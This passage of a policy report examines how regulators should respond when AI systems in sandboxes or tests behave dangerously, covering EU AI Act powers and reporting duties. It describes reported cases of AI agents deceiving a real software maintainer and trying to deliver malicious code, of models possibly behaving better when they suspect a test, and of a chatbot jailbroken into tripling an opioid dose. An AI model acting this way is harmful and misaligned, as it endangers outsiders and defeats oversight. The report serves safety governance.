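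AISI tested the point directly in an analysis published on 23 October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took the saved record of the worst run and cut it off just before the agent submitted its malicious code. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers edited that summary to add up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the agent was on the real internet. They then let the model continue in a simulation that couldn't reach anyone.

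With all 16 additions in place, Mythos 5 carried on with the attack or prepared to in every one of 25 attempts. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25. That is a large improvement from one instruction. But three in 25 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 31%, and no hospital would accept even the bottom of that range as its only protection. (Such an instruction might work better in its usual place, among the operator's own instructions, than in a summary.)

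In the same experiment, the researchers also asked the model directly about the maintainer. After about four additions, it answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour didn't change. So if the hospital's engineers ask the heart assistant in the first hours whether it would ever alter a prescription, and it replies that this would be dangerous and wrong, they have learned almost nothing about what it will do and should rely on the access records instead.

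### Which lessons apply to a sandbox

The same order of work applies to a sandbox, and so does the main design lesson. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access each time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests in July and no longer is. AISI set out its wider security changes on 1 October.

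A sandbox may not be able to act as quickly as AISI did. AISI owned the machines and employed the people who could turn them off. In a sandbox the company usually runs the system, so stopping it will take longer unless the plan gives someone on site a way to turn it off. AISI also deliberately removed safeguards to find the limits of the models' ability, whereas most sandbox trials test a product as its makers intend to sell it, with the safeguards on.

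### Why the rates are poor predictions

The failure rates from AISI's incident may not apply to other tests. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, or 3%. The intervals in the table show the true rates compatible with these counts if the runs were independent. The last column comes from a separate experiment by Järviniemi and colleagues, who put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

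| Model | Runs with unsanctioned actions in July | Rate | 95% interval | Rate of attempted attacks in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 10% to 36% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% | 7% |

If the two models were equally prone to this behaviour and the runs were independent, a gap this large would appear only about 2% of the time. Mythos 5 is therefore probably more prone to it, and the simulations support this conclusion.

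But the runs weren't all independent. Some agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online. AISI describes the 19 actions as a few connected behaviours and traces most of them to one agent's sustained activity. If four of the nine Mythos 5 runs went wrong only because of such leftovers, excluding them would bring the count to 5 of 39, or 13%. The real number of linked runs could be higher or lower. At least some of the behaviour did recur separately, since iTnews reports that four Mythos 5 runs independently found the same way to expose attack tools to the internet.

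Linked runs can also mislead in the other direction. If a company runs thousands of agents on the same internet, each agent has more to find that other agents left behind, so the rate might rise with the number of agents.

How often the behaviour occurs depends heavily on the setting. The rate for Mythos 5 was 60% in the simulations, almost three times the 21% in AISI's July count, even though the simulations counted only attempts to deliver malicious code. Each simulated agent began with a record of failed attempts, which may have made desperate measures more likely. Neither figure is the model's rate in ordinary use, which nobody has measured. For the first hours, it is enough to know that the behaviour happened more than once and in more than one model.

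### Grading the finding

After containment, the company and the authority need to agree on how serious the finding is. Classifying the event won't settle this, because definitions differ. The OECD's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Raises Global Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated label, classes a dangerous capability that hasn't yet hurt anyone as a "hazard" rather than an "incident". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also counts events that could have caused harm as incidents. The doubled prescription would be equally dangerous whether it was classed as a hazard under the first definition or an incident under the second.

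Four questions are more useful. The answers in the table are what a reasonable person might give on the first day.

| Question | The heart assistant | The worst run in AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Could it happen outside the test? | Yes, at any hospital where the booking login opens other systems | Unknown; the filters were off, but it happened on the real internet |
| How severe would it be? | A doubled dose of some heart drugs can kill | Attackers could control the computers of people who install the software |
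| How many people could it reach? | 200 in the trial, and every user after launch | Everyone who uses the project, and perhaps users of other software built on it |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, until the patient takes the tablets | Only partly; the project can withdraw the code, but not what it has already done |

Severity and reversibility should set a minimum grade for the finding. If the behaviour could kill or permanently injure somebody, and nobody could reliably undo it in time, the finding gets the highest grade even if it threatens only one person. For lesser harms, the number of people at risk and the chance of a repeat outside the test can move the grade up or down. Many organisations instead score each of these factors from one to five and multiply the scores. That's a mistake here, because a fault that would kill a patient can get a low total if it can reach only that patient.

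The heart assistant gets the highest grade under this rule. The pharmacist undid the change, but only because she happened to spot it before the patient collected the tablets. If the hospital's software had blocked the entry until a pharmacist approved it, the grade could be lower.

On the first day, many of the answers will be "unknown". An unknown should count as the worst plausible answer until somebody has evidence for a better one, which gives the company a good reason to gather that evidence quickly. The record should specify the evidence needed. For the first question, it might be a list of the logins in use at the other hospitals that plan to buy the assistant.

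Two people should grade the finding separately before they compare answers, and one of them should have had no part in running the trial. If they disagree, the higher grade applies for the moment. The authority uses the grade to determine how senior a person must decide whether the trial continues, and how soon.

### What a test result can prove

By the evening, the engineers will probably have tried to make the assistant repeat the doubled dose. They may fail, and someone will suggest that it was a fluke.

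The original event counts for more than the failed attempts to repeat it. If the logs confirm that the assistant doubled a dose, it can double a dose, however many later attempts fail. The event sets a lower bound on the assistant's capability, because it might do more with another patient, more time or better tools. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* summarises a similar finding: tests usually cap how much computing an agent may use, and raising the cap changes the capability they measure.

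When the sandbox reports a lower bound on a system's capability, it should state exactly what the system achieved. Mythos 5 has shown that it can plan and sustain a campaign of deception against real people. Its attempts failed, so the July incident doesn't show that it can get malicious code past a careful maintainer. A single incident also doesn't show how often the system would behave this way. The sandbox should check the logs too, because a faulty test can record a success that never happened.

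Failing to reproduce the behaviour proves much less. If the assistant would misuse the login in 5% of such conversations, engineers who tried 20 times would have a 36% chance of seeing no misuse. They may also have left out whatever triggered the behaviour, such as something the patient mentioned three weeks earlier.

Sometimes a model passes a test only because practical obstacles stopped it from misbehaving. In the simulations by Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in 500 runs. The researchers read its reasoning and found that it held back mostly because of practical barriers, and less because the attack was harmful or out of bounds. It might well behave differently where the barriers are lower. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 tried to deliver malicious code in 8% of its simulations, but in 153 of 200 it ran out of working memory before the test was due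 to end, so the true figure may be higher.

A model may also behave well because it has recognised the test. Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 behaved far better in the simulations. Mythos 5.1 attempted an attack in 0.3% of runs, and Opus 5.5 made no attempt in 300 runs. But these models also suspected much more often that the exercise was testing their conduct, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement is real.

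The opposite excuse, that a system misbehaved only because it believed the setting was simulated, is less convincing. Mythos 5 often stated on poor grounds that its target was simulated. For instance, it treated the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was fake. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation.

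For the heart assistant, the engineers should record how many times they tried to repeat the event, with which version and under what conditions. They should then try again in the copy of the hospital's systems, using the patient's whole conversation history. Until they can explain why the assistant doubled the dose, repeated tests without the error aren't a reason to lower the grade.

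## Deciding whether to suspend, narrow or continue the trial

By the next morning, the hospital has revoked the assistant's login and copied the logs. The finding has the highest grade, and nobody can explain why the assistant doubled the dose. The engineers want two weeks to look for the cause. The authority has to decide whether to suspend, narrow or continue the patients' trial during that time.

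| Choice | When it makes sense | How it could fail for the heart assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with closer monitoring | Any harm would be minor, or somebody could undo it in time | The alert may come after the patient has taken the tablets |
| Add human review | A person sees every dangerous action before it takes effect | A pharmacist who reads only the replies won't see a new prescription |
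| Narrow the use | The danger comes from one function that engineers can remove | The assistant may reach the same records another way |
| Pause | The harm could be grave and nobody knows the cause | Patients lose help they have come to rely on |
| End the trial | No fix is in sight, or the risk outweighs anything left to learn | The cause may never come to light |

Closer monitoring is the cheapest option and the easiest to agree on. But it protects patients only if someone notices an error and reverses it before it harms them, as the pharmacist did once by chance.

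Human review is stronger, but it takes staff time and misses some errors. Checking 600 answers a week at two minutes each takes 20 hours. If 1% of the answers contain a serious error and the pharmacist catches four out of five, about one a week still gets through.

The four-out-of-five figure may be optimistic. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists chose the right grade 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

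Narrowing the trial is appropriate when engineers can trace the danger to one function. The limit has to be set in the software's permissions, because AISI's experiments showed that an instruction not to attack doesn't always work. The authority should also be fairly sure it has found the right function, which it can't be on the second day.

A pause is therefore the sensible default for the heart assistant. The authority would stop all live answers about medicines, have nurses send the reminders, and let the engineers work in the copy of the hospital's systems. The pause should have a written question to answer and an end date, or it can continue for months because nobody wants to approve the restart. The authority also needs the legal power to impose the pause if the company objects.

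### Can an EU authority pause a trial before it knows whether a fix exists?

Article 57(11) of the EU AI Act allows authorities to halt, for a while or for good, "the testing process, or the participation in the sandbox" when "no effective mitigation is possible". On the second day, the engineers are still trying to find out whether effective mitigation is possible.

The answer depends on whether the condition applies only to suspending a company's participation or also to suspending the tests. If it applies only to participation, the authority can halt the tests because of the risk alone, and has to rule out a fix only before suspending the company from the sandbox. The comma after "process" supports this reading. If the condition applies to both, the authority has to show that no fix would work before it can halt even the tests.

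There are good arguments for allowing an early pause:

- The Act's preamble says that significant risks should lead to adequate mitigation and, "failing that", to suspension of development and testing. Mitigation can fail to arrive without being impossible.
- Article 57(11) leaves authorities' existing supervisory and corrective powers intact, so an authority that could halt a dangerous test under other law can still do so.
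- The same paragraph requires adequate mitigation of significant risks. Until somebody understands the fault, a pause may be the only mitigation that qualifies.
- In its 1998 rulings on the ban on British beef, the EU's Court of Justice held that institutions may protect health without waiting until a risk is fully proven.

A company's lawyer could reply that a preamble can't override an article. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act provided for suspension "until such mitigation takes place", and lawmakers presumably had a reason for replacing those words with the present condition. The lawyer could also cite Article 57(11), under which authorities are to use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation".

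The European Commission took the stricter view in its December 2025 draft of the common sandbox rules. It left out the comma, so that either kind of suspension is allowed only when mitigation is impossible. It also left out the word "effective", so a company could argue that any mitigation, however weak, rules out a suspension. The word does appear in one of the draft's three grounds for treating mitigation as impossible, but that ground is circular because it applies when the conditions for suspension under Article 57(11) are met, and one of those conditions is that mitigation is impossible.

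The preamble to the final regulation, which appears in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026), doesn't mention suspension, so it doesn't show whether the Commission kept the strict wording in the binding article. Even if the Commission did, an implementing regulation can't take away a power that the Act grants.

An authority can probably pause the tests while it investigates, but this is an interpretation, and courts have had little chance to rule on it because so few sandboxes are open. The draft's other two grounds for a pause, a breach of the plan and a reasoned request from the company, are safer. A company that wants to keep the authority's trust can request the pause itself.

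Companies are right to worry about early pauses, because a start-up with six months of money left may not survive an open-ended one, whatever the investigation finds. The final regulation's preamble describes an appeal for companies refused entry to a sandbox, with rights to be heard, to see their file and to receive reasons. It has no equivalent passage for suspended companies, although national law may protect them. An authority would do well to offer them the same rights anyway.

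### The clearer rules for tests on real people

The heart assistant's trial involves patients, which gives the authority a stronger legal basis for acting. Under the original text of Article 60 of the Act, a company that finds a serious incident during a real-world test of a high-risk system must mitigate it immediately. Failing that, it must suspend the test until the mitigation is in place, or end it. This duty applies even if nobody has yet worked out whether a fix is possible.

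Article 60 is written for real-world tests outside sandboxes, but Article 76 requires market surveillance authorities, which enforce EU product rules, to check that real-world tests inside sandboxes comply with it too. Article 76 also lets them suspend or end a test, or require the company to change any aspect of it. They can act after a serious incident, or when they have other grounds for thinking that the test doesn't meet the Act's conditions. They must give reasons and explain how the company can challenge the decision.

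For the heart assistant, the second trigger matters more, because the cancelled dose probably wasn't a serious incident. One of the Act's conditions is that qualified people effectively oversee the test, and the doubled dose is good reason to doubt that they did. The authority could therefore order a pause without proving that mitigation is impossible. It could also order the company to narrow the test, an option Article 57(11) doesn't mention.

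These powers don't cover a danger that turns up in a simulation, and they apply only to the kinds of system that the real-world testing rules cover. The July 2026 amendments extended those rules from 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. The sandbox authority may also need the market surveillance authority's signature, since the two can be different bodies. Where both powers are available, a careful authority would cite both articles in its suspension order.

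### A deadline for stopping

Neither Article 57(11) nor Article 76 sets a deadline for the decision, but US rules for medical device trials do. Under 21 CFR 812.46(b), the sponsor of a trial must immediately evaluate any "unanticipated adverse device effect". If the sponsor determines that the effect presents an unreasonable risk to the people in the trial, it must terminate the trial, or the parts that present the risk, as soon as possible. It must do so within five working days of that determination and within 15 working days of first learning of the effect.

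The five-day limit keeps a sponsor from delaying action on a decision it has already made, and the 15-day limit keeps it from investigating indefinitely. A sponsor that reaches its conclusion on day 13 has only two days left to stop. Because the rule covers "parts" of a trial, the sponsor can end the dangerous part and continue the rest.

Besides injuries, the definition includes any other unanticipated serious problem with a device that relates to the safety or welfare of the people in the trial. The doubled dose in the invented case would plausibly count, even though a pharmacist cancelled it.

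But the rule has two weaknesses. First, the sponsor decides whether the risk is unreasonable, and if it finds the risk acceptable, neither limit forces it to stop, though the ethics committee and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can still step in. Second, fifteen working days is a long time for software. In those three weeks, the heart assistant would answer another 1,800 questions. The worst agent in AISI's July test ran its whole campaign in a day and a half.

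An AI sandbox could keep the deadlines but pause the trial before the authority decides. The pause would begin at once and lapse after 15 working days unless the authority issued a reasoned decision to extend it. Patients would be protected from the first day, and the company would know when to expect an answer.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Officials in Utah faced a similar choice over a real trial in April 2026. Doctronic, a US health company, has a chatbot that renews prescriptions. Utah's sandbox waives rules, and on 6 January the state announced an agreement letting the chatbot do work the law reserves for licensed professionals. The announcement, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), lists the pilot's measures, including timely refills, patient satisfaction, safety and cost. The state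 promised to publish the findings.

After a patient confirms their identity on a website, the chatbot asks about their medicines and medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It can then renew the prescription or pass the patient to a doctor at Doctronic's telehealth service, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). It may renew prescriptions for certain chronic conditions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

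The pilot has three phases, which give doctors less and less to do.

| Phase | What a doctor checks | Can a bad renewal reach the pharmacy first? |
|---|---|---|
| One | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Only if the doctor misses the problem |
| Two | Renewals soon after the system issues them | Yes |
| Three | A random sample | Yes, and a doctor may never see it |

Doctronic has to show consistent safety in one phase before it can start the next. Politico reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. As with the heart assistant's answers, 250 renewals without an error would still be compatible with an error rate of 1.2%.

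Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had gone live. In a letter dated 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026), though the Associated Press dates the letter to March. The board argued that a refill is a clinical decision, in which somebody has to check for side effects and new drug interactions, adjust the dose, and ask whether the drug still works. Without this review, the board warned, patients may stay on outdated or second-rate treatment for months or years.

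The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a reply from the directors of the professional licensing division and the AI policy office. They argued mainly that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal. They noted that they received detailed monthly reports and could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also described the board as advisory and said it should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

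The board has a stronger case than it made in its short letter. The harm it describes is slow, and a patient who stays on a drug that a good doctor would have stopped doesn't produce an incident. A pilot judged by its incidents may therefore look safe when it isn't. The safety of phase one also depends on reviewers staying alert through hundreds of routine approvals, and the mammography experiment gives reason to doubt that they will. A pause would have caused most patients little trouble, because they could still have renewed their prescriptions in the usual way.

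The state's case is strong too. If a doctor has to approve every renewal, patients should be about as safe as they were before. They may be safer, because the chatbot has to ask about side effects, allergies and interactions every time, which a busy practice may not. The board identified no injured patient or faulty renewal in its letter. Late refills also hurt people, and the pilot might reduce them. Stopping the pilot would have halted the collection of evidence that could settle the argument. Before the launch, the state had consulted several medical professionals and adopted many of the safeguards they suggested.

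The state's refusal to suspend the pilot was reasonable given what was known in April. But its main reason was that a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, and that applies only to phase one. After that, the system would issue renewals before a doctor had seen them. The two sides argued about whether to suspend the pilot, but the decision about whether to let it advance was more important. The state invited the board to look at the data as it came in, but didn't offer it a formal say in that decision.

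The directors named two measures to review with the board: how often the AI and the physician agree, and how often the AI passes a case to a physician. Neither would settle the dispute alone. Agreement of 99% is reassuring if the AI was too cautious in the other 1% of cases, but alarming if those were dangerous renewals that a doctor caught. High agreement could also mean that doctors approve whatever they see. The state could test for this by slipping invented bad renewals into the queue and counting how many the reviewers stop.

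Random sampling in phase three would be slow to find a rare fault. Suppose the system handles 1,000 renewals a month, makes a dangerous mistake in two of them, and doctors check 5%. The first mistake would take ten months, on average, to appear in the sample.

Clinical review can also miss deliberate manipulation. Early in 2026, Mindgard, an AI security testing company, reported that its researchers had manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot into tripling a patient's dose of the opioid OxyContin. This doesn't show that the Utah system would do the same, because the pilot excludes controlled substances and a doctor would have to approve the renewal in phase one. But it is a good reason to have outsiders attack the Utah version before phase two. When the state described its reviewers in April, it listed medical specialists, public health experts and regulators, but no security testers.

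In July, doctors were still reviewing every refill, but Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The medical board still wanted the pilot halted, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026). The pilot was apparently still running on 12 October, when *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) described the state's regulators as letting algorithms handle routine renewals. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene (Associated Press, 2026, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*), which leaves the decision largely with the state.

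### Who should make the decision

Utah's AI policy office negotiated the agreement with Doctronic, announced it as a "groundbreaking partnership", supervises the pilot and can cancel it. In April, the directors wrote that the state doesn't promote any private company and has no financial interest in the result. That may well be true, but officials can also have their reputations at stake. In January, the state had told the public that it was the first to "safely evaluate" this technology. After making that claim, officials will find it harder to treat an ambiguous result as a reason to stop.

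The licensing division signed the refusal, which provided some check because the division has no special duty to encourage AI. But both bodies belong to the Department of Commerce, whose executive director had praised the approach in the January announcement. Five AI specialists oversee the programme, and none of them is a doctor.

The EU's AI Act creates a similar conflict. The authority that runs a sandbox, and may have chosen the participant, also decides whether to suspend testing, and the Act requires it to use its discretion to support innovation.

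Many large drug trials separate these roles. An independent data monitoring committee, usually a few doctors and a statistician with no stake in the product, meets on a fixed schedule. It reviews the results for each treatment group, which the sponsor and the trial's doctors normally don't see. A charter written before the trial sets out what the committee will examine and how it will reach its recommendations.

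The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows why this is useful. Heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, and doctors were already prescribing drugs to suppress those heartbeats. The trial's planners were so confident in the drugs that they initially designed it to test only for a benefit. In April 1989, the investigators stopped two of the drugs on the monitoring board's recommendation. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on those two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

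The problem in Utah was that the medical board had no notice of the trial, no agreed role in it and no fixed point at which the state had to hear its opinion. Its advisory status was normal, because most monitoring committees only advise and the sponsor makes the final decision. The board also represents a profession that could lose work to the product, so it isn't an ideal monitoring committee. An independent committee would need people with less at stake on either side.

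The comparison has limits. Individual doctors in the heart trial could hardly have noticed the extra deaths, because their patients were already at high risk. Comparison with the placebo group revealed the harm. A sandbox with 200 patients and no comparison group gives a committee much less evidence, and the committee will have to base many of its decisions on single events.

Independent members can also be too cautious, because they may be blamed if a patient dies and get no credit if a useful product arrives a year earlier. And a small sandbox may not be able to afford a committee for every trial. A country could instead appoint one standing group for all its AI trials, with a statistician and a security tester as permanent members and a specialist who joins for each product. The group would advise on whether a trial should stay paused, continue in a narrower form or move to a riskier phase.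 It wouldn't need to meet in the first hours, when the chief pharmacist can already turn the system off.

In the EU, the authority would still have the legal power to suspend the trial. But the sandbox plan could prohibit testing while a committee recommendation to pause is unresolved. If the authority disagreed with a recommendation, it could resolve it by publishing its reasons. A company that kept testing before the recommendation was resolved would breach the plan.

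## Who must be told, what, and by when

When the authority pauses the trial on the second morning, perhaps a dozen people know that the heart assistant doubled a dose. The patient may not know, and the data protection authority, the other hospitals that plan to buy the assistant and the officials in Brussels probably don't. Nobody has been harmed so far, and many of the laws that could make the company tell these people and organisations apply only after someone has been harmed.

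### The sandbox authority

The AI Act's articles don't expressly require participants in an EU sandbox to report a dangerous capability, though the authority may well discover it because its officials supervise the trial. The closest the Act comes is a passage in its preamble, reproduced by the compliance company Prighter, under which participants are expected to cooperate with the authorities and act "expeditiously and in good faith" to mitigate significant risks. So a company could fix the problem the same evening but not tell the authority for a month.

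Tests on real people carry firmer duties. Under Article 60, the company must report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority. It must also tell that authority if it suspends or terminates the test, even if nobody is harmed. But this second duty has no deadline, and it doesn't apply if the company repairs a fault overnight and continues the test.

The FCA's rule is broader. Its Principle 11 requires firms to be open and cooperative, and to disclose anything of which the regulator "would reasonably expect notice". Firms must notify the FCA immediately of the most serious matters, including some that may happen but haven't yet. Under a similar rule, the heart assistant's maker would have had to notify the regulator on the first day. However, the firm has to judge what the regulator would expect to hear, and after five good weeks a company may sincerely believe that nobody needs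 to hear about a misconfigured login.

A sandbox plan can remove that judgement by requiring a phone call within 24 hours of any trigger in the plan, and a written report within three days. Article 73 of the AI Act, which sets the deadlines for reporting serious incidents, lets companies send a partial report first and complete it later. It also requires them to tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect later analysis of the cause. A sandbox plan should copy both rules.

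### What Cruise left out

A prompt report can still mislead. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise briefed regulators the next day. By then more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise later hired to investigate. The staff at the briefings planned to play a video of the crash without explaining it. Internet problems disrupted the video in some meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left it out of a written report to the federal road safety regulator.

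California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, partly because it believed Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later, Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide. It later paid $112,500 to settle with California's public utilities regulator, $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator, and a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting it had filed a false report. The suspension did Cruise far more harm than the fines. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

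Cruise told regulators about the crash but left out that its car had then dragged a person trapped beneath it. A regulator who knew only about the collision would mostly have blamed the human driver. The dragging mattered more for the safety of other road users because it showed that a Cruise car could misread a crash and keep driving. In November 2023, the company recalled 950 cars to fix this.

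The heart assistant's maker could make the same mistake by writing, "A configuration error led to an incorrect prescription, which a pharmacist cancelled." That would be true, but it would leave out that the assistant responded to a patient's request for more tablets by using a login it was never meant to use for this. The written report should therefore begin with what the system did. Somebody who has read the logs should also tell the authority the most serious findings aloud, rather than rely on officials to find them in an attachment.

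### Test subjects

The patient whose dose the assistant doubled should hear about it the same day, preferably from her own doctor. The AI Act is weak on this point because Article 61 doesn't require the company to tell people in a real-world test about a danger it discovers after they agree to take part. Before they agree, the company must explain the test's purpose, its conditions, any inconvenience, and how to have the system's decisions reversed. People can leave at any time without giving a reason, but that right is of little use if they don't know about the danger.

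US rules on medical research are better on this point. Where appropriate, the consent form must state that researchers will tell participants about significant new findings that might affect their willingness to continue. An EU sandbox plan could include the same commitment in one line.

European data protection law fills part of the gap. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a breach includes unauthorised access to personal data or an unauthorised change to it. If a breach is likely to create a high risk for people, the organisation in charge of the data has to tell them without undue delay. That organisation is probably the hospital, and it seems clear that it must tell the heart patient whose recorded dose was doubled. It is less clear whether it must tell the other 199 patients, because the assistant could open their records but may never have done so.

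Patients should still hear something within a day or two. A frightened patient may stop taking her tablets, so the message has to start with what to do. She should keep taking the dose her doctor prescribed, compare it with the label on the box, and ring the nurse if the two differ. If the hospital can check all the prescriptions in an afternoon, it should do that first and ring anyone with a wrong entry before writing to the rest.

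### Affected outsiders and other regulators

People outside the trial have less protection. Under the AI Act, incident reports go to authorities, and companies have no general duty to warn strangers whom their systems have harmed or targeted. AISI warned such people through GitHub in July. A sandbox plan should name someone to give these warnings, since outsiders won't know about the sandbox.

Other organisations may have the same fault. The supplier of the hospital's booking software may have sold the same overly powerful login to 30 other hospitals. The supplier needs to know quickly, and it can fix the problem without seeing any patient records.

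Several regulators may already be taking part in the trial, because the EU AI Act requires sandbox authorities to involve those whose remit covers the system. But their participation doesn't replace the formal notices required by the laws each regulator enforces.

Two of these notices matter for the heart assistant. Under the GDPR, the hospital must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the assistant counts as a medical device and the trial as a clinical investigation of it, the EU's Medical Device Regulation also applies. Its Article 80 requires the sponsor to report any fault that might have led to a serious adverse event if nobody had intervened or "circumstances had been less fortunate". The fault the pharmacist caught by luck fits that description almost exactly. EU guidance allows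 two days for the report if other patients are in imminent danger and seven days otherwise.

The doubled dose is therefore reportable, but mostly because it happened to change a medical record and the product may be a medical device. Without those two features, the company might not have had to tell anyone.

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office learns of a problem in a sandbox mainly when an authority suspends the testing or a company's participation, because Article 57 requires the authority to report that decision to the Office. If the company pauses the trial voluntarily, the authority may have no decision to report. The pause is good for patients, but it can leave the AI Office unaware that two countries have found the same problem.

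The European Union's July 2026 amendments also changed where some serious incident reports go. If one company or corporate group makes both an AI system and the general-purpose model beneath it, the AI Office usually supervises the system and receives the reports. It must promptly pass the information to the authority in the country where the company or its legal representative is based. Suppose such a company, based in Ireland, makes a hiring tool that causes a serious incident in Spain. The amendment expressly requires the AI Office to inform Ireland's authority but doesn't mention Spain's, which would have received the report directly under the ordinary rule. Medical devices are an exception and stay with national authorities.

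Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", but companies and their critics disagree about what it covers. OpenAI notified EU authorities about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems. Euractiv notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be to require a report.

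It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). One likely reason is Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act's drafters were probably thinking of planned tests, not an agent that breaks out of a simulation. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

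### The deadlines, and which of them apply now

The table gives the deadline for the first report under each set of rules. Days are calendar days unless the table says otherwise, and they generally run from when the company becomes aware of the event.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | In force in December 2026? | Does the cancelled double dose trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days | On paper | No |
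| AI Act, Article 73 | A death | 10 days | On paper | No |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Any other serious incident | 15 days | On paper | Probably not |
| AI Act, Article 60(7) | A serious incident in a real-world test | As in Article 73 | Probably | Probably not |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | A serious incident involving one of the most powerful models | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | Yes, for companies that signed | No |
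| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes | No |
| US device trials, 21 CFR 812.150 | An unanticipated adverse device effect | 10 working days | Yes | Plausibly |
| FCA's duty of openness | Anything the FCA would reasonably expect to hear about | Immediately for the gravest matters | Yes | Yes, in a comparable financial trial |
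| GDPR | A data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | Yes | Yes |
| EU medical device trials | A serious adverse event linked to the device, or a near miss | 2 or 7 days under EU guidance | Yes | Yes, if the assistant is a medical device |

These deadlines are the latest the company may report. Article 73 requires it to report as soon as it establishes a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one.

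The entry reads "on paper" because Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026 but has very little to apply to until December 2027. It covers only high-risk systems, and the July 2026 amendments left it unchanged but postponed the rules that define those systems. Those rules start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market when the rules start are mostly exempt until their makers change the design significantly.

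Article 60, by contrast, identifies the systems it covers by referring to lists in the Act's annexes, so its reporting duty probably applies already. If so, the duty to report serious incidents starts 16 months earlier for a company that tests a hiring tool on real people than for a company that sells one.

The Act's definition of a serious incident also includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A lawyer could argue that the doubled dose qualifies, since data protection is a fundamental right and the login exposed medical records. But that argument would make almost any leaked file a serious incident, and authorities will probably require a worse breach.

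California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, death or injury after a developer loses control of one, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth applies, even if no one is injured, when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

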